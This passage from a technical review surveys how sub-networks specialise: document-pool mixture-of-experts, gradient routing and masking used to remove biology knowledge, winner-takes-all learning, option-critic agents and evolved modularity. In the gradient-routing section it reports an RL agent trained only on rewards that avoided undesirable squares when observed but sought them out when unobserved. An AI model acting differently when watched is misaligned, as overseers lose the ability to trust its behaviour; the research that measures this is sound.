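*EMO* compares a model with pools to an ordinary MoE of the same design. The model with pools has 14 billion parameters (1 billion active) and 128 experts per layer, and was trained on a trillion tokens. *EMO* describes the two models' performance as matching. The model with pools scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU, but 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of benchmarks.

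The difference was much larger when the researchers kept only the experts that a subject used most.

| Experts kept | Drop with document pools (points) | Drop in the ordinary MoE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 | About 10 |
| 12.5% | About 3 | About 15 |

A single example prompt was enough to find a good subset of experts. On MMLU's miscellaneous questions, which have no common subject, the subsets did worse than small models trained from scratch, as one would expect if the subsets hold knowledge of particular subjects. This is evidence of functional specialisation in groups of experts, but it does not show what any single expert represents.

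Document pools also changed the routing patterns. When the researchers clustered tokens by their router probabilities, the ordinary model's clusters corresponded to kinds of words, such as prepositions, while the clusters with document pools corresponded to topics, such as health or US politics. Part of this follows from the training rule, which sends the tokens of one document to the same experts. But the rule doesn't require two documents about health to share a pool, so it doesn't by itself explain why different documents were grouped by topic. The ordinary model apparently used the wide balance scope too, which suggests that a wide scope allows division by topic but may not be enough to produce it.

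Together with the hashing results, this suggests that a full model's accuracy depends little on whether people can recognise its division of labour. A recognisable division matters more to someone who wants to use, remove or inspect one part.

The rule also worked better when applied from the start of training. With 16 experts kept, an ordinary MoE that switched to the rule for only the last 50 billion tokens scored 35.4% on MMLU, against 39.9% for the model trained with pools from the start. This agrees with the evidence that early routing is hard to improve later, although the late version also had far less training under the rule.

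### Masking gradients by label

In all these designs, the assignment determines both which experts run and which ones learn. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with a method of the same name, which lets the full network process every example but restricts which parts learn from it.

The designer first chooses a region of the network, such as a few neurons in each layer, and labels some of the data that should train it. Each label comes with a mask $m$, which is 1 for neurons that may learn from the example and 0 for the rest. With $a$ for the neurons' activity, the layer passes on

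$$a' = m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where stop leaves a value unchanged but blocks its gradient. The forward pass is therefore the same as usual. In the backward pass, the gradient for each neuron is multiplied by its mask. If two neurons have activities of 2 and 5, a mask of $(1, 0)$ and incoming gradients of 0.3 and −0.4, the next layer still receives 2 and 5, but the gradients become 0.3 and 0. The weights that feed the second neuron learn nothing from this example. Unlabelled data train the network normally.

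Cloud and colleagues first tested this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first half of these numbers and 5–9 to the second, and added a penalty that discouraged unnecessary activity. A separate decoder, trained on all ten digits but given only the second half, could reconstruct 5–9, but its output for 0–4 was almost constant. This is direct evidence of representational specialisation, because the decoder would have learned to use any information about 0–4 in that half.

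In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed the learning signal for the single token "California" to one dimension of the hidden state in layers 6 to 18. Besides "California", the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California.

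Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption and propose an explanation. Labelled examples create useful features in the chosen region. Because the region also runs on related unlabelled examples, those features already reduce the error on them, so training puts little pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features. The argument resembles Saxe and colleagues' race between pathways.

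A comparison with DEMix supports this explanation. Cloud and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and tried to remove knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. They labelled only some of these stories, used gradient routing to assign the labelled ones to particular neurons, then deleted those neurons. This raised the error on forest stories more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. Removing DEMix's forest expert raised the error only when every forest story was labelled, because any unlabelled ones had trained the other expert. The forest expert never ran on those stories, so it couldn't absorb knowledge from them.

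They also applied the idea to an agent with two experts that learned to reach two kinds of square, one desirable and one not. The training signal showed which kind the agent had reached, but only in some episodes. Those episodes updated the matching expert and trained the gate to use it, while the rest trained the network normally. With 5% of squares under observation, the expert for the desirable square did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation. An agent trained only on rewards learned to avoid undesirable squares that were under observation and seek out those that were not.

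A test in a larger model had less clear-cut results. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the error on hazardous biology texts by 1.69, but raised it on general educational text by 1.94, so the region had also become important for ordinary text. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on general text and retrained it on two biology examples. After this, the increases were 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for general text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the measurement only reduced the biology increase to 0.17.

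### Missing and wrong labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed the method to make the separation cleaner. Masking the gradient of a neuron's activity also blocks the gradient to earlier layers, and it doesn't prevent updates to the weights applied to the neuron's output. The paper's method, selective gradient masking, computes all gradients and then discards those for weights that the example may not update, with different treatment for three kinds of text.

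| Text | Designated weights during the forward pass | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | On | Designated weights only |
| Unlabelled | On | All |
| Labelled as other subjects | Set to zero | All except the designated weights |

The last row trains the rest of the network to work without the designated weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons per layer for Spanish. When they left 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the final model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of the information in the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. If the developers had filtered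 out the labelled Spanish instead, the model would have learned from all the unlabelled Spanish. Leakage stayed at 2% or less with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

To find out where unlabelled text has its effect, the researchers turned off all masking in a trained model and measured its gradients. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the Spanish region than English text did, and larger gradients there than in the rest of the network. This partly supports absorption. But in the rest of the network, Spanish and English gradients were of similar size, so size alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters. The model was trained with perfect labels, so the measurement doesn't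 show how absorption begins when some labels are missing.

A classifier can also mislabel English text as Spanish. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error. Gradient masking removed Spanish better than filtering unless the classifier caught all the Spanish text, and its advantage was largest when the classifier caught 40–80%. But models trained with masking usually predicted English less well than those trained with filtering. The gap was greatest when the classifier was accurate, which is also when filtering works best.

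### The cost in accuracy

A test on Wikipedia gives a better idea of how much performance is lost with realistic labels. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters and tried to remove knowledge of biology, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives each final error as lost computation. A loss of 99% means an ordinary model would reach the same error with 1% of the training computation.

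| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general subjects because more general text replaced the removed articles. Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter, with a loss of about 5% on everything else. The removal was also hard to reverse. Restoring the original performance took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a trained model.

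The region didn't learn biology well, however. Even before the researchers switched it off, the model's biology performance was equivalent to an 85% loss of computation. The model had therefore never learned much of the biology that seemed to be removed, perhaps because biology articles could update only one attention head and 64 of 4,096 neurons per layer. With a larger region and looser masks, the equivalent loss of computation on biology was 30% before removal and 88% after it. That model would be more useful to someone who wants both a version with biology and one without, but removing the region leaves more biology knowledge in the model than either filter does.

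## Selecting whole sub-networks by reward, by best performance or by evolution

Most of the designs so far choose a sub-network before testing how well it will do. Another approach tries the sub-networks first and selects by the result, which may be the error on an example, the reward from a series of actions, or a score in an evolving population. These signals differ greatly in how specifically they guide the features inside a sub-network.

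### Training only the best performer

Suppose $K$ sub-networks all make a prediction $f_k(x)$ for the same input. The winner-takes-all loss is the smallest of their errors:

$$L_{\text{WTA}} = \min_k\, \ell\big(f_k(x),\, y\big)$$

Only the winning sub-network gets a gradient. With squared error, this rule is the limit of the 1991 mixture likelihood as the assumed noise shrinks to zero, if the gate weights are equal. The winner learns by ordinary backpropagation, so each of its weights gets its own correction, and the competition determines only which examples it learns from.

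*Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (2024) describes this rule as the basis of multiple choice learning, a family of methods for inputs with several possible answers. If an input's answer is equally likely to be 1 or 3, two competing predictions can settle at 1 and 3 instead of at the average, 2.

The predictions can also get stuck. If they start at 2 and 10, the one at 2 wins every time but stays there because the pulls towards 1 and 3 cancel. The one at 10 never wins, so it never moves. *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning* (2023) calls this collapse and measures it by counting how often each prediction wins. It found no collapse in its audio experiments, even with the plain winner-takes-all rule.

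One remedy, annealing, lets every prediction learn at first. Each prediction's share of the learning signal is proportional to $e^{-\ell_k/\tau}$, where $\ell_k$ is its error and $\tau$ is an adjustable temperature. The 1991 credit $r_i$ has the same form when the gate weights are equal. At a temperature of 50, the prediction at 10 gets 17% of the signal when the answer is 1 and 28% when it is 3, so it moves towards both answers. As the temperature falls, the rule approaches winner-takes-all. In this example, two nearly equal predictions close to 2 start to separate once the temperature is below 2.

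*Compote* (2026), a method for recommender systems, uses a loss equivalent to that of annealed multiple choice learning. It also adds a rule for combining the predictions when the winner is unknown because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

### Experts that undo image transformations

In *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) selected which network would learn from each image without knowing the correct answer. They took half of a set of handwritten digits and changed each image in one of ten ways: a shift of four pixels in one of eight directions, inverted contrast, or added noise. Ten small convolutional networks, the experts, each tried to restore every changed image. Another network, the discriminator, scored how much each result looked like an unchanged digit from the other half. Only the expert with the highest score learned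 from the image. The training data included no labels for the transformations and no matching originals.

In 7 of 10 runs, each expert learned to undo exactly one transformation. In the other three, one expert learned to undo two transformations and another learned to undo none. A separate digit classifier recognised 40% of the transformed images. After the experts restored them, it did almost as well as on the originals, where it recognised 99%.

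The result depended on how the experts started. Parascandolo and colleagues first trained all of them to reproduce their input unchanged. When they skipped this step, only one run in ten went reasonably well, and training five times as long didn't help. One expert would win images from many transformations early on, and the others couldn't catch up. Having too many experts did less harm than having too few. With 16 experts, six won no images and the other ten were enough. With six, the classifier's accuracy never got above 72%, although the way the experts shared the transformations made some sense, such as one expert handling three leftward shifts.

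Experts with 16 times as many parameters still specialised, and at most two of them took on two transformations each. A single network of that larger size, trained alone on all the images, learned only to invert contrast, so learning several transformations was evidently hard even with plenty of parameters. The result is therefore compatible with the premise that sub-networks specialise only if handling several parts of the task makes them less accurate. That loss of accuracy may come from the difficulty of training as well as from limited size.

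*Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2023) argues that competition isn't enough, because a discriminator can't choose reliably between experts with equivalent outputs. Its method therefore forces the experts' outputs to be orthogonal. The earlier experiments count against the strong form of this argument, since the experts that started out almost identical were the ones that specialised well. One expert's early lead across many tasks seems to have been a bigger problem than similarity between experts.

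### Choosing among options by reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its actions, without correct answers to copy. An option is a sub-policy that chooses the actions for a while, together with a termination function $\beta$, which gives the probability that the option ends in a given state. A high-level policy then picks the next option. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how to train the options and termination functions from the agent's total reward. The designer sets the number of options but doesn't specify what each one is for.

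Some of the resulting options had recognisable roles. In the video game Seaquest, one of two options handled sequences with upward moves and the other those with downward moves. In a game about steering a ball through a maze, the agent consistently used one option near the goal.

However, the reward carries little information about features. For each action, the active option gets one number for how well things went, and training makes the action more or less likely accordingly. In the video games, all options also took their input from the same layer of 512 neurons, and each added only a linear layer of its own. The options could therefore specialise in behaviour, but they had no hidden features of their own.

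Options trained this way often shrink until they last a single step. Let $Q(s, \omega)$ be the expected reward from continuing option $\omega$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ the expected reward from letting the high-level policy choose again. The value on arriving in $s$, and its derivative, are

$$U = (1 - \beta)\,Q(s, \omega) + \beta\,V(s), \qquad \frac{\partial U}{\partial \beta} = V(s) - Q(s, \omega)$$

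If the high-level policy always picks the best option, $V$ is the highest of the $Q$ values and the derivative is never negative, so training can make termination more likely but never less likely. The reward doesn't favour longer options either, because an agent can solve any such task optimally by choosing one action at a time.

In other runs, a single option takes over. Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic*, explain that the termination rule drops a worse-looking option before the agent has explored it properly. The leading option then gets all the practice, much like the favoured experts in a collapsed router. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, lists both failures and describes a general solution as an open problem.

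### Making options last and making them differ

Bacon and colleagues kept options from getting shorter by adding a small margin to $Q - V$. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified such a margin as a deliberation cost, a penalty of $\eta$ for every switch. Their reason was that choosing an option takes time and computation. Longer options spread the penalty over more steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is about $0.11\eta$ per step for an option that continues with probability 0.9, and $\eta$ per step for a one-step option. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes the penalty as how much better another option must be before it replaces the current one.

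The right charge depends on the scale of the rewards. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) avoids a fixed charge by training it to match how much more the current option is worth than the best alternative, or zero if it isn't worth more. Suppose option A is worth 10 in some state and option B is worth 9.8. The table shows how strongly each rule pushes the active option to continue (positive) or stop (negative), ignoring discounting.

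| Charge for switching | Option A active | Option B active |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.2 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Lead over the best alternative | +0.2 | −0.2 |

In a test on a small four-room map, an earlier method that bases its penalty on how long an option has run produced options that lasted 27 steps on average, but the agent took 69 steps to reach its goal. With the value-based penalty, options lasted 3 steps and the agent took 19. Long options are therefore not necessarily useful. Ammoura and colleagues also note that their results are not evidence that the options have distinct meanings.

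Other methods more directly encourage options to differ. *The Termination Critic* (2019) trains each option to end in a small, predictable set of states, regardless of reward. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) changes this objective to favour diversity among options, and *Disentangling Options with Hellinger Distance Regularizer* (2019) pushes the options' action probabilities apart. Kamat and Precup reward the agent when its options would act differently, and encourage options to end in states where they differ most. In simulated walking tasks, this kept both options in use where the original method relied on one. The use of both options is weaker evidence here that the task itself has two parts, because the method rewards different behaviour whether or not the task needs it.

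### More options without more specialisation

Agents often do better with more options. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, used the four-room map to test whether this benefit comes from dividing the work. They compared the original method with a version that chooses a new option at every step, and with one that also tries random actions inside each option during training. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal, with attempts cut off at 1,000 steps.

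| Options | Learned termination | New choice every step | New choice every step, plus random actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Learned termination made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from options staying active for several steps. Liu and Jing trace the improvement to a fault in how each option learns. The usual settings multiply every update by 250, so one slightly lucky result can raise an action's probability from 25% to over 99.9%. The option then almost never tries another action in that state.

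In the most heavily randomised version of the map, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in 59% of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the share of states in which *every* option was stuck fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight, so the extra options served as backups. Once random actions had fixed the problem of stuck options, a single option was enough, and adding more made the agent perform worse.

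These options are lookup tables, so they have no features to examine, but Liu and Jing also found that exploration allowed one option to solve the task when they used neural networks. Their result suggests that studies can't infer a division of labour just because performance rises with the number of sub-networks, since eight sub-networks that fail in different places can outperform one without any of them specialising.

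### Evolving modular networks

Simulated evolution makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score best. It computes no gradients, so a feature survives only through its effect on the full network's score.

Evolution toward a fixed goal usually produces non-modular networks, even if it starts from modular ones. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually score higher. For example, a network of two ten-neuron modules has 200 possible one-way connections between the modules and only 180 within them, excluding self-connections. Some change that links the modules will nearly always raise the score.

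Kashtan and Alon found in 2005 that changing the goal can prevent this. According to the summary in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, modular networks evolved when successive goals combined the same sub-goals in different ways, with one module for each sub-goal. Suppose the goal alternates between "an object on the left and one on the right" and "an object on either side". A network with a separate detector for each side only has to change how it combines them. A tangled network may need many changes at once, so it adapts more slowly after every switch.

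The effect isn't universal. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that it appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some types of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change in this way. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, a model of hosts and parasites with alternating targets never evolved greater modularity. In the main version, the entire target alternated, so shared sub-goals were not guaranteed. Modularity didn't increase either in a version where only half the genes took part.

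Changing goals may not be necessary for modularity either. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that gene networks become modular when they have to produce a new pattern of activity while preserving an old one. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that selection for a second pattern raised modularity, and more so in networks with few connections. The overview of explanations in *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* includes the possibility that modules arise with no advantage of their own, for example through gene duplication.

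Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and selected networks for low connection costs as well as performance. One task was to recognise objects on the left and right sides of an artificial retina. The networks became significantly more modular than those selected for performance alone, and adapted faster to new tasks. The 2012 preprint adds that their modularity was about as high as the highest achieved by changing goals. The result also held when the cost was based on the number of connections instead of their length, and on a different set of tasks in Boolean logic.

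*The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) also reports that another group replicated the main result in the design of communication networks on computer chips. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) found that a connection cost also produces modules within modules. Without the cost, these did not evolve even when the task had the same nested structure. But sparse wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions. In Béna and Goodman's recurrent networks, modules with few connections between them could still do overlapping work.

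### Equal results from different features

A rule that compares only results gives the same score to two sub-networks with the same results, even if their internal computations differ. Parascandolo and colleagues' experts have five layers, each of which can shift an image by at most one pixel. To move a digit by four pixels, an expert can shift it by one pixel in any four layers and leave it in place in the other. These five solutions have different hidden states but identical outputs, so the discriminator scores them equally. The expert's initial weights and the path of training determine which one it learns.

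Connection costs avoid this limit because they make selection depend on the networks' wiring as well as their results. Changing goals avoid it less directly, because a network's internal organisation affects how well it scores after the next switch. Methods for keeping options distinct compare how long options last, where they end or which actions they take, so they affect features only through behaviour.

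A feature that looks like a product of selection may have another source. Parascandolo and colleagues' experts also worked on letters from unfamiliar alphabets, and the researchers could apply three of them in turn to undo three transformations at once. But the experts had competed only on digits with a single transformation, so the competition could not have favoured these abilities over a solution that worked only on digits. The abilities more likely come from the experts' convolutional design, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image.
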